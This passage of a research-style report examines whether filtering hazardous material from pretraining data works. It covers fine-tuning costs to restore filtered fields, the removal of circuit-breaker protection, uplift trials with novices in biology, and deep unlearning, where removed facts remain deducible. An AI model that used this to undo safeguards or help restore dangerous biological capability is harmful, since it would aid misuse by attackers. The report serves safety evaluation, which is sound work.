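Models of every size recovered with fine-tuning. The 3-billion-parameter model needed 14 to 24 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is a billion billion operations) to match the unfiltered model's loss on viral proteins. That would take 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a common data-centre GPU, and cost $47 to $79. The range is wide because the researchers checked the largest model only four times during fine-tuning.

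They also tested whether the models could predict the effects of mutations, which is closer to practical use. At 3 billion parameters, this ability returned after 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs, about a third of the computation needed to match the loss. In the medical experiments, by contrast, large differences on test questions remained after the models matched on text loss. This may be because predicting mutations depends on statistical patterns across many proteins, and learning those patterns also reduces the loss. Answering medical questions depends more on separate facts, each of which accounts for very few words in a text.

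At 650 million parameters, fine-tuning closed a loss gap of 0.36 to 0.44 on viral proteins and raised the loss on non-viral proteins by 0.011 to 0.026. Someone who restored the filtered field this way would therefore give up little of the model's ordinary ability.

As shares of pretraining, the budgets in these experiments are all below half a percent:

| Model | What fine-tuning achieved | Tokens | Share of pretraining |
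|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1.03 billion parameters, document filtering | Matched text loss | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |
| The same size, token filtering | Matched text loss | 0.23 million | 0.001% |
| The same size, document filtering and suppression | Matched text loss | 2.09 million | 0.010% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion parameters | Test ended, with no recovery point stated | 305 million | 0.055% |
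| Maiwald and colleagues, 3 billion parameters | Matched loss on viral proteins | About 0.8 to 1.3 billion | 0.25% to 0.4% |

Restoring the protein model cost less than $80, even though it needed the largest share of pretraining. The dollar cost also depends on how expensive the original training run was, so a small percentage can still be a large sum.

### Whether larger models cost more to restore

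Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining computation to recover. Maiwald and colleagues, who measured the share in pretraining tokens, found that it rose with model size, and they note the conflict.

Maiwald and colleagues trained models of every size on the same 315 billion tokens, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more text, as developers usually do. The total against which Rathi and Radford measured fine-tuning therefore grew with model size, so fine-tuning can take a smaller share of that total even when the amount of fine-tuning rises.

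Glarou and Jaggi, who also gave larger models more text, publish enough figures to show how much depends on the unit. Between their smallest and largest document-filtered models, which had 113 million and 1.03 billion parameters, the cost of matching text loss changed as follows:

- The number of tokens fell from 0.13 million to 0.10 million.
- The share of pretraining tokens fell from about 0.006% to 0.0005%.
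- The computation rose about sevenfold, because each token costs more in a larger model.

Still, the method of counting can't explain everything, because the number of tokens needed for recovery rose with model size in the protein models. The two smallest had recovered by the first check, after about 0.13 billion tokens, while the largest needed at least six times as many. Maiwald and colleagues had expected larger models to need fewer tokens, and the larger models did improve faster with each step. But the larger unfiltered models had learned much more about viral proteins, so their filtered counterparts had more to learn to match them.

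In the medical models, this gap hardly changed with model size. Document filtering worsened the loss on correct answers to medical questions by 1.39 in the smallest model and 1.27 in the largest. A larger model that learns faster and has about the same gap to close should need fewer tokens, which is what Glarou and Jaggi found. With suppression, however, the number of tokens needed rose from 0.39 million to 2.09 million. The effect of size therefore depends on the safeguard and on how much more a larger model would have learned without it. All these models are small by current standards, and each team trained only one model from scratch for each combination of size and method.

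### Knowledge that is hidden and knowledge that is absent

A fine-tuned model may do better because it learned something new or because fine-tuning uncovered something it already knew. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a way to tell these apart. They fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts that unlearning was meant to remove, then tested them on other facts that nobody could work out from the first set. Accuracy on those other facts returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. The fine-tuning hadn't taught the models these facts, so they must still have been in the weights.

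The same test would work with the 200 invented clocks. Each clock has its own arbitrary number of teeth, so training a model on the numbers for 150 clocks gives it no information about the other 50. If it then answers correctly about those 50, it had already learned their numbers. A model that had never seen the numbers would do no better on those 50 than before, apart from lucky guesses.

O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on text unrelated to biology. The filtered models' scores on proxy knowledge didn't change, but models protected only by circuit breaking quickly lost that protection. Unrelated text can't have taught the circuit-broken models biology, so they must have had the knowledge all along. This is some of the best evidence that filtering prevents a model from learning the knowledge instead of just suppressing it.

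A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own documents could remove circuit breaking by accident, but it would be unlikely to teach a filtered model the field that was left out of its training data.

The test requires independent facts, and many abilities can't be split up that way. Maiwald and colleagues trained their filtered 3-billion-parameter model to predict mutations using only non-viral proteins. Its average score on viral proteins, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, rose from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of the original gap to the unfiltered model, although that model also improved with the same training and stayed 0.091 ahead. The training improved a general skill that carried over to viral proteins. It can't have uncovered hidden knowledge of them, because the filtered model had never been trained on any. An evaluator who saw only the rise in score might wrongly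 conclude that the filter had failed.

Gains on held-out medical papers are ambiguous for a similar reason. Medical papers share vocabulary and style, so practice on some of them helps the model predict others whether or not it had any hidden knowledge.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers usually have no unfiltered version of a model to compare it with before release. OpenAI instead asked how dangerous a skilled, well-funded attacker could make gpt-oss. In the resulting paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) describe fine-tuning gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and letting it browse the web for the biology tasks.

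The resulting model did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk level in both areas. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models of the time, but it wasn't a substantial advance. OpenAI used these findings in deciding to release gpt-oss.

This kind of test comes closer to a real attack than text loss does, because it combines fine-tuning with retrieval and measures performance on relevant tasks. But it is weak evidence about filtering. The model may have fallen short of o3 because it was less capable in general, not because its training data was missing anything. O'Brien and colleagues also note that OpenAI didn't report how many examples or steps the fine-tuning took, so nobody can place the result on the same scale as the others. o3 is also a dated standard of comparison, since both open and closed models have improved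 considerably since 2025.

### The text is harder to get than the computation

The computation required is a weak barrier for models of the sizes tested. O'Brien and colleagues argue that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost. Their longest test would have cost about $50 per run. A model a hundred times larger would need about a hundred times the computation for the same text, or roughly $5,000. However, it would also need more GPUs working together and might have more knowledge to recover.

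Suitable text can cost much more. The researchers who created the proxy papers and test questions reported spending over $200,000 on their datasets and evaluations. On that basis, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that collecting good fine-tuning data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help. O'Brien and colleagues used a ready-made collection that included the papers behind the test questions. Someone restoring the field with less relevant text would probably gain less from the same amount of training.

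O'Brien and colleagues expect truly hazardous material to be harder to assemble than proxy papers, but they say nobody understands well how the effort put into a dataset affects fine-tuning results. Their attacks also set no upper limit on what a better method could recover from the same papers.

Obtaining training data is much less of an obstacle for protein models. Maiwald and colleagues leave the cost of finding sequences out of their estimate because most of the relevant data is public. They suggest controlling access to such data, and one of their results supports this. When they removed data on only some groups of viruses, the damage stayed mostly within those groups, so the model didn't easily compensate by using data on the others. Controls could work only for data that isn't already widely available.

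The developer can restore the field much more easily than an outsider because it still has the documents it filtered out. Rathi and Radford found that most of the benefit of filtering comes from early in training. They conclude that a developer could add the missing material back later at reasonable cost and offer the complete model to trusted users. They expect the same process to be expensive for an attacker, but Glarou and Jaggi's small budgets make this doubtful when the attacker only needs to match text loss.

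Filtering separates the hazardous documents from the rest, so it leaves the developer with the collection that someone restoring the field would otherwise have to build. If the original text is public, even releasing the filtered copy could let someone identify the missing documents by comparing the two. O'Brien and colleagues kept their filtered data private, as did Maiwald and colleagues.

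## What the model adds for a user who already has the missing step

Someone who needs only one missing step doesn't have to restore the rest of the filtered field. How much the model then helps depends on how far they would have got without it, which marginal uplift measures:

marginal uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with the user's other resources)

P is a probability. The other resources are whatever the user would otherwise rely on, such as books, web searches, colleagues and other AI models. If an equally good unfiltered model is already free to download, a new model adds little for anyone who has the unfiltered one, whether or not the new model's developer filtered its training data.

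Researchers often report a ratio instead of a difference. A rise from 1% to 3% triples the chance of success, but the marginal uplift is only two percentage points.

### Multiplying the steps

If every step has to work, the simplest estimate multiplies their chances:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

Each p is the chance that the user completes that step, so it depends on the user's manual skill and tools as well as the model's advice. Multiplying these probabilities assumes that the steps are independent, so that success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at another.

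The table applies this to the four-step repair of the Tarrow clock, using probabilities invented for illustration. Step 2 is the missing step, and 0.4 is the chance that an owner who starts without it finds or guesses it.

| Owner and tools | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Whole repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks step 2, no model | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Lacks step 2, filtered model | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.292 |
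| Lacks step 2, unfiltered model | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.656 |
| Has step 2, no model | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Has step 2, either model | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 |

For an owner who lacks the step, the unfiltered model raises the chance of success by 0.596 and the filtered one raises it by 0.232. Filtering therefore lowers this owner's chance of success by 0.365 (0.6561 − 0.2916, rounded up). An owner who already has the step gains 0.579 from either model, so filtering makes no difference. The filtered model helps this owner far more than the one without the step, because the missing step no longer limits the benefit of its advice on the other three.

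Filtering therefore protects only against users who lack the step. Its average benefit across all owners is:

average benefit = 0.365 × share of owners who lack the step

If 80% of owners lack the step, filtering lowers the average success rate by about 29 percentage points. If only 10% lack it, the reduction is less than four points. The share can also change after the model's release. If one owner posts "three teeth backwards" on a collectors' forum, many others can learn the step, which moves them into the bottom two rows of the table.

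The bottom row assumes that the filtered model is as good as the unfiltered one at the other three steps and uses the supplied step perfectly. The open-book results make the second assumption plausible, but only for questions that the supplied text answers in full. If the filter had also removed some ordinary clock knowledge and lowered the chance of success on each of the other steps from 0.9 to 0.8, an owner with step 2 would succeed 51% of the time instead of 73%. Removing that knowledge would give some protection even against people who have the step, but it would also make the model worse for everyone who repairs clocks.

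### When a search can find the step

O'Brien and colleagues argue in a footnote that when a model's search tool can find the harmful information, the model probably adds little, because a person could use the same tool directly. This argument is convincing if the search returns everything the person needs. For example, an owner who finds the complete Tarrow manual may have little use for a model.

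The argument is less convincing if the search returns only step 2. Every owner who runs the search then has that step, which raises the chance of success without a model from 0.06 to 0.15, but the model can still add 0.579 to that chance. In this example, an easy search makes the filter useless, but the model is still useful because finding a fact about the strike wheel doesn't teach anyone to fit a pin.

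The argument can also be about the person instead of the tool. Someone able to track down an obscure step probably knows the field well and needs less help with the rest. The model's uplift for owners who have step 2 then depends on how good they already are at the other three steps:

| Chance at each other step without the model | Whole repair alone | Whole repair with the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
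| 0.7 | 0.343 | 0.729 | 0.386 |
| 0.8 | 0.512 | 0.729 | 0.217 |
| 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0 |

At 0.9, the model adds nothing and O'Brien and colleagues' conclusion holds. The disagreement is therefore about how strongly having the missing step correlates with skill at the other steps.

How much the model adds probably depends on how the user got the missing step. A clockmaker who worked out the Tarrow's mechanism by taking one apart can certainly fit a pin, but someone who copied the answer from the clockmaker's forum post may never have opened a clock. A short fact, such as a number of teeth, passes easily from skilled people to unskilled ones, so the first people to know it may need little help from a model while the people they tell need a lot. A step that takes a page of expert explanation spreads less easily, and whoever can use it probably has other relevant skills.

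### Novices in a laboratory

The invented probabilities are based on the assumption that a model's advice makes each step much more likely to succeed. The best public test of that assumption comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either only the internet or the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The participants worked alone for eight weeks on five biology tasks, using low-risk materials. They received goals and safety training but no instructions for reaching the goals.

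The main measure was success at all three core tasks. Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 achieved it (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The measured uplift was −1.4 percentage points, and a rough calculation from these counts gives a margin of error of seven or eight points in either direction. The trial can't rule out a small benefit, but it doesn't support anything like the 60 points that the unfiltered model adds in the clock example.

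Results on individual tasks were a little more favourable to the models. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the nonprofit that ran the trial, reports that the group with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 69% succeeded with models and 55% without. Even this difference fell just short of statistical significance when Hong and colleagues counted everyone who had enrolled, though it was significant among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions.

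Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimated that AI assistance multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes both a modest decrease in the chance of success and a substantial increase.

The clock example changes considerably if we use this estimate and assume that the model multiplies the chance of every step it can help with by 1.42 instead of raising it to 0.9. An owner who has step 2 then goes from a 0.15 chance of success to 0.43, an uplift of 0.28. For an owner who lacks it, the chance is 0.244 with the unfiltered model and 0.172 with the filtered one, so filtering lowers it by only 0.072. A weaker model leaves less for filtering to prevent, but in this example it still helps the owner with the step more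 than filtering hinders the owner without it. The trial doesn't support applying one multiplier to every step, as these figures do. Hong and colleagues estimated a ratio of only 1.32 for the three core tasks together, with no sign of the gains compounding.

The trial was also too small, given how few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks.

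The models are also out of date. Most of the trial took place before GPT-5 came out, and participants got access to it only on day 28. In a post from METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's leaders notes that four new leading models came out during the trial. He argues that researchers should repeat such trials about every six months. He also says the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat.

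### Whether the steps were independent

Active Site describes the chance of succeeding at all three core tasks as the product of the chances for each task. The trial's figures show why this is only an approximation.

| Group | Cell culture | Cloning | Production | Product | All three (observed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With AI models | 69% | 16% | 18% | 2.0% | 5.2% |
| Internet only | 55% | 18% | 12% | 1.2% | 6.6% |

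The observed rates are well above the products, partly because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try the production task. Allowing for this raises the expected rates only to about 2.9% and 2.2%. Only nine people succeeded in total, so chance may explain some of the remaining gap. But careful and capable people would also naturally do well at several tasks, while others would do badly at most of them.

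Multiplying the average success rates of the steps underestimates how many users complete a chain if those who are good at one step tend to be good at the others. Suppose half of users manage each of three steps 90% of the time and the other half only 10% of the time. The average rate for each step is 50%, and the product of the averages is 12.5%. But almost three-quarters of the skilled half complete all three steps, so the true success rate is about 36.5%. An evaluator who measures each step separately in different people would miss both the higher rate and the fact that nearly all the successes come from the skilled half.

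If people who are good at one skill tend to be good at others, those who find the missing step unaided are more likely to be skilled, and the model adds less for them. The trial can't show how strong this effect is, because its participants were all novices and none of its tasks measured the ability to find a hidden fact.

### Wrong advice and unskilled hands

Many people read the trial as evidence for the importance of tacit skill, which people learn by doing and can't easily put into words. A model can explain how to fit a pin, but it can't steady the owner's hands. If the chance of fitting the pin stays at 0.6 regardless of the advice, an owner who has step 2 succeeds 49% of the time with the model (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9) instead of 73%. Even perfect advice on the other steps can't raise the chance of a successful repair above 60%.

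Some of the trial's results fit this explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may convey hand skills better than text. But cell culture was the easiest core task, although experts had expected it to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. More than half of the internet-only group did it without one.

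Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) later found, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, that bad advice was also a large part of the problem. They worked with other researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and RAND, a research institute, to check the participants' conversations with AI models against their laboratory notebooks. They focused on one task in which participants had to make some choices at a computer before doing any work by hand.

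The trial's original records suggested that 56 of the 60 people who began this task with AI help had made the right choice of materials. Only 12 of them went on to succeed, which made the work by hand look like the main obstacle. But many participants had requested several alternatives, and their notebooks showed that they often used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues recounted the results according to what each person used in their last attempt:

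| Stage reached with AI help | People |
|---|---|
| Began the task | 60 |
| Used the right materials | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the people whose plan could have worked, 41% succeeded, about twice the rate for everyone who began. If the other 31 had started with a correct plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 people would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better at the hands-on work. Still, one correct decision early in the task might have made a large difference.

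A user who already has the correct missing step from an outside source can avoid a mistake that they and the model would otherwise have made together, and that would have spoiled the later steps. In this task, the models had general knowledge of the subject but still gave wrong advice about the particular case, so supplying the right choice might have helped even a user with an unfiltered model.

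Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. They expect newer models to produce more uplift, but they base that prediction on the models' answers, and nobody has yet published a comparable laboratory trial with those models. These counts cover only the group with AI models, so they don't show how often the internet-only group chose wrongly.

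### A study that gave everyone the key paper

Models have helped much more with tasks on a computer, which involve no hand skills. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people without expert training in biology on eight sets of difficult questions and design problems. Some participants could use leading models from the first half of 2025, while the others had only the internet.

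Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to over 17% with them, or about three and a half times as high. Zhang, Knight and colleagues describe this as a 4.16-fold improvement, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, the odds of a right answer with models divided by the odds without them. Novices with models also outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four question sets that had expert scores.

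The closest published evidence on people who already have the missing information comes from a long virology design problem, which was the one exception to the general improvement. Everyone received the published paper that described the underlying method. People without models scored 0.582 on average and people with models scored 0.534, a difference well within chance. Zhang, Knight and colleagues suggest that having the paper removed the need to search the literature and made the problem a matter of interpretation.

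This weakly supports the argument that people who can find the information need less help. Only 15 people worked on the problem. The instructions accidentally left out a required section, so the researchers had to drop three of the ten grading criteria for one part. No group worked without the paper, so the study can't show how much the paper helped.

A more basic difficulty is that the paper described the method behind the whole problem. This is more like giving a clock owner the full Tarrow manual than telling them how far to turn one wheel. An owner with the full manual may need no help with any step, but one who knows only how far to turn the wheel still has three steps to complete. The result therefore fits O'Brien and colleagues' argument for users who have the whole method, where it was already convincing, and leaves open the case of users who have only the missing step.

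### Finding out what went wrong

The clock calculation has so far allowed only one attempt, but real users can try again. How much another attempt helps depends on whether they can tell which step failed.

An owner who lacks step 2 and has no model has a 6% chance of completing the repair. If this owner makes up to three complete attempts but learns nothing from a failure, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 17% (1 − 0.94³). If the owner can tell after each step whether it worked, and can try each step up to three times before going on, the chances for the four steps rise to 0.875, 0.784, 0.936 and 0.875, and the chance of completing the whole repair is 56%. The calculation assumes that a failed attempt does no damage and that attempts are independent. The second assumption is optimistic, because an owner who misunderstands a step may make the same mistake three times.

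Diagnosis can therefore be more useful than advice on any single step. A filtered model may be able to diagnose problems with the steps its training data covered. But if the pin won't come out, a model trained without information about the strike wheel may identify the pin as the cause, and the owner may break the pin. An owner who has step 2 can rule out that explanation and ask the model a better question.

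The evidence on troubleshooting is mixed. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* says textbooks alone can't teach someone to work out why an experiment failed and correct it next time. It also reports that the latest models score 55% to 61% on a test of 322 virology troubleshooting questions, while individual experts averaged 22% on the portions they took. Novices using models scored 28%, so they got much less help than the models could provide.

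Written questions also leave out part of the difficulty, because the question writer has already decided which observations matter. A person with a failed experiment may not know what to report. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told the newspaper that the models often gave quick answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". In the trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image to them.

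OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data, because everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments and conflicting observations. OpenAI reports improvements from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra and describes where models still fall short. The tasks measure how well a model interprets data, but not whether a novice would collect the right data or act correctly on the answer.

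Other recent assessments also measure models more than the people who use them. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology test questions no longer reveal much about current models, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult questions. Those gains are a reason to doubt that the 2025 trial still describes what models can do. However, Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. Practical work may therefore still limit uplift, even for people with training.

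### Knowing that something is missing

People can look for a missing step only if they realise it is missing. A filtered model's instructions for mending a Tarrow may skip step 2 and still look complete, and an owner who has never repaired a clock has no reason to doubt them.

Hong and colleagues suggest that, with AI models in general, novices may not recognise when an answer is wrong or incomplete, or know what to ask next. The computer-based study gives some indirect support. When participants with models said they were completely certain of an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for participants without models. The models therefore made people's confidence somewhat more accurate but left them badly overconfident.

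In the clock example, the 0.4 chance at step 2 could be the product of two chances. Suppose half of owners notice that something is missing, and 80% of those who notice then find or guess the step (0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4). A filtered model that correctly warned every owner that something must hold the pin in place would raise the chance at step 2 from 0.4 to 0.8, even though the model didn't contain the missing step. The whole repair would then succeed 58% of the time instead of 29%, and the benefit of filtering would shrink from 0.365 to 0.073.

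A model with good general knowledge of clocks might well warn the user that its instructions may be missing a step. Developers normally want a model to be honest about its uncertainty, but here the user would learn from that honesty what to search for. The filter protects more if the model doesn't notice the gap, but then an ordinary clock owner gets incomplete instructions with no warning.

Some people have the step without knowing it matters. An owner might have an old note that mentions three teeth and never connect it with the stuck pin. Until somebody explains the connection, this owner is in the same position as someone who lacks the step. An unfiltered model could explain it as soon as the owner asked about the repair. A filtered model could do so only if the owner thought to include the note and the model could work out from general knowledge why it was relevant.

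### Skill can raise uplift as well as reduce the need for it

Skilled people may get better results than others from the same model. Hong and colleagues point out that people with expertise can ask precise questions, recognise wrong answers and fit good advice into work they already understand. The argument about search, however, assumes that more skilled people gain less, which follows if the model gives everyone the same final chance of success, as in the clock example.

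Suppose a novice with step 2 goes from 0.5 to 0.6 at each of the other three steps with the model's help, because some of the advice is wrong and the novice can't tell which. A hobbyist goes from 0.7 to 0.9, and a professional from 0.95 to 0.97. These numbers are also invented:

| Owner with step 2 | Alone | With the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.125 | 0.216 | 0.091 |
| Hobbyist | 0.343 | 0.729 | 0.386 |
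| Professional | 0.857 | 0.913 | 0.055 |

Hobbyists gain the most because they have enough skill to use the model's advice but still need it. Someone who has found one obscure step but not the rest of a procedure may well be at this level. If so, trials with complete novices would underestimate the uplift for the users whom filtering hinders least.

The laboratory trial offers little evidence either way. Earlier biology experience didn't significantly change how much the models helped with cell culture, but the trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory practice. The METR post notes that the trial directly tested only one threat, a novice using AI for laboratory work. Expert teams would be much harder to study, partly because experts are harder to recruit and success at original research is harder to define.

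### Separating the step from the skill

None of these studies compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one, and none gives a single missing step to some participants but not to others. Researchers could do both by building invented clocks like those in the proposed test of filtered models, and assigning people at random to six groups:

| | No model | Filtered model | Unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|---|
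| No note | Baseline | What a filtered model adds | What an unfiltered model adds |
| Note with the missing step | Value of the step alone | What a filtered model adds to the step | Whether filtering still matters |

Assigning the note at random would separate having the step from being skilled, so the bottom row would show how much a model helps an ordinary person who happens to have the step. The researchers could then have another group search for the step on a website where it was hard but possible to find. If the people who found it needed much less help than those who received the note at random, the argument about search would be right in practice. If they needed nearly as much help, skill at finding a fact would be mostly unrelated to skill at using it.

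To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 15% to 30%, the researchers would need about 120 people in each group, or 720 in all. That is almost five times as many as in the laboratory trial, which cost $1.9 million according to METR. A trial with clocks would not need a biology laboratory or a safety review for dangerous materials, but it would need a filtered model that can hold a useful conversation, which O'Brien and colleagues' models were never trained to do.

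## Choosing which link to remove

Developers can choose which step to remove, though they can't control who finds it. Some steps are much harder than others to find, pass on or work out.

### Facts that follow from other facts

A chain is the simplest case, but knowledge more often forms a network, in which several sets of premises lead to the same result. Even if a filter deletes every page that states step 2 of the Tarrow repair, a model can still infer that step from the two collectors' notes about the strike wheel's teeth and release notch.

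*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes superficial unlearning, which removes only the target fact, from deep unlearning, after which nobody can deduce the target from what remains. In the paper's example, a model has to forget that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If the model still knows that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross, anyone who gets those two facts out of it can deduce that Wyatt is Camila's child.

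To state this exactly, let K be the set of facts the model knows and R a set of rules, such as "if Z is X's husband and Y's father, then Y is X's child". The deductive closure, Ω(K, R), contains the facts in K and everything that follows from them by applying the rules repeatedly until nothing new appears. If U is the set of removed facts, the model has deeply unlearned the target T when

T ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

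In words, T does not follow from the facts that are left. The definition concerns unlearning, but it applies equally well to filtering if K is what a model would learn from the full training data and U is what the filter prevents it from learning.

Deleting everything would satisfy this definition, so Wu and colleagues also define a minimal removal set. Removing the whole set stops T from following, but removing only part of it does not. A target can have several such sets. For the Tarrow, the developer has to delete the direct statements of step 2 and one of three other facts: the number of teeth, the position of the notch, or what a release notch does. Anyone cutting a replacement wheel needs the number of teeth, and every clockmaker needs to know what release notches do, so deleting the position of the notch does the least harm.

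The choice is harder in a large network. Wu and colleagues wanted to find the minimal set of facts closest to what an unlearning method had removed, but this problem can be NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. They used a random search instead. It removes one fact from each combination that implies the target, does the same for every fact it has removed, and then puts back any fact that didn't need to be removed. For more than half the facts in their test data, the search found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets.

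### Forgetting one family relationship

The test data described 100 invented people through 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, with 48 rules connecting the relationships. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned four models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on all of these facts. They then used four unlearning methods to remove 55 of the relationships, one at a time.

Each attempt received two scores. Recall is the share of a minimal removal set that the method removed, using whichever set gives the highest recall. Accuracy is the share of facts outside that set which the model kept.

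No method averaged 0.8 or more on both measures. When the researchers pushed recall to at least 0.8, the best method for each model kept only 62% to 77% of the other facts. That is a heavy loss for forgetting one relationship, although forgetting some relationships required removing more than ten facts. Most of the damage was to facts closely related to the target. On the two Llama models, gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the unwanted text less likely, kept over 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships.

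Even a recall of 0.8 may not be enough, because failing to remove one fact in a minimal set can leave the target deducible. Families are an unusually hard case, though, since strict rules connect almost every relationship to several others. Technical knowledge probably has fewer exact deductions and more loose ones.

Removing a fact can also fail when a model can loosely infer it from related facts. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that has unlearned that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retains the facts that the mountain has a summit crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. They extracted the related facts that unlearned models still held, along with the models' confidence in each, and had a stronger model judge how well those facts supported the target. Even facts held with low confidence could substantially undermine the removal.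 A filter that leaves a model with vague knowledge of the premises may therefore not prevent it from inferring the conclusion.

### How many facts the user has to supply

Suppose T follows from A with B, or from C with D. Removing only A fails, because C and D still lead to T. Removing both A and C works. If both derivations used B, removing B would be enough. In either case, the filter also has to delete direct statements of T.

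Now let a user hand facts back. The supply count is the smallest number of removed facts the user has to supply before T follows again, leaving aside T itself:

supply count = the smallest number of removed facts in any one derivation

The last column below shows the chance that a user knows enough to restore T if 30% of users know each removed fact, independently of the others. All the numbers are invented.

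| Ways to derive T | Facts removed | Supply count | Users who can restore T |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with B, or C with D | A | 0 | 100% |
| A with B, or C with D | A and C | 1 | 51% |
| A with B, or C with D | A, B and C | 1 | 36% |
| A with B, or C with D | A, B, C and D | 2 | 17% |
| A with B, or B with D | B | 1 | 30% |
| A with B, or B with D | A, B and D | 2 | 15% |

With A and C removed, the user needs only one of them, so the chance is 1 − 0.7², or 51%. Removing all four facts lowers it to 17%, because the user needs both halves of a pair. Removing B alone in the second network, where both derivations share it, protects better than removing A and C in the first, although the supply count is 1 in both cases.

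A minimal removal set always has a supply count of 1. By definition, every member is needed to block T, so returning any one of them brings T back. Such a set removes only enough to stop people who supply nothing, with no margin against those who supply one fact. To gain a margin, the developer has to remove more than is needed to block T on every path, since the user will take the weakest one.

The count overstates the protection when people find several removed facts together. If one collector's page gives both the number of teeth and the position of the notch, the owner can recover both with one search. Counting separate discoveries would be better. The count also has to include indirect routes. If B follows from E and F, removing B gives no protection while E and F remain.

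Limited evidence suggests that missing pieces of a skill have to be restored one by one. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained a chess model only on games without a check. They then trained it on 3,072 replies to checks by a knight, which a player can never block. In new positions with a knight check, the probability it gave to legal moves rose from 57% to 90%. This training didn't help in positions where the only legal reply was to block, where the probability fell slightly, from 39% to 35%. The model needed separate training on blocks to raise it to 89%. The result may not apply to supplying a fact in a prompt, since the model had only 9.7 million parameters and learned a chess skill through training.

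### A method that searches for paths and cuts them

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, September 2026) describes a method for automatically choosing which facts to remove. The method starts from the subject of the target fact and asks the model for related facts, following the names in the answers until it reaches the object. It also decodes names from the model's internal activity that don't appear in the answers, which uncovers more paths. Another language model then discards paths that don't support the target. Finally, the method weights each fact by the model's confidence in it and computes a minimum cut, the set of facts with the lowest total weight that breaks every remaining path. It therefore tends to keep the facts the model is most confident in.

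They tested the method on two open-weight models with 27 and 31 billion parameters, using 100 facts from the Harry Potter books for each. One such fact is that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, which follows from their having the same father. The researchers compared unlearning the targets alone, the targets with the facts in the cut, and the targets with every supporting fact the search had found.

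In the table, the path score measures how far the model lost the supporting paths, with 1 meaning every path was broken. The last column is the share of questions about nearby, unrelated facts that the model answered the same way as before. Both are averages over five unlearning methods.

| Model | What the model had to unlearn | Facts | Path score | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
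| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets alone | 100 | 0.76 | 89% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and cut | 236 | 0.92 | 79% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and all supporting facts | 616 | 0.95 | 67% |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets alone | 100 | 0.41 | 92% |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets and cut | 232 | 0.63 | 90% |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets and all supporting facts | 639 | 0.80 | 39% |

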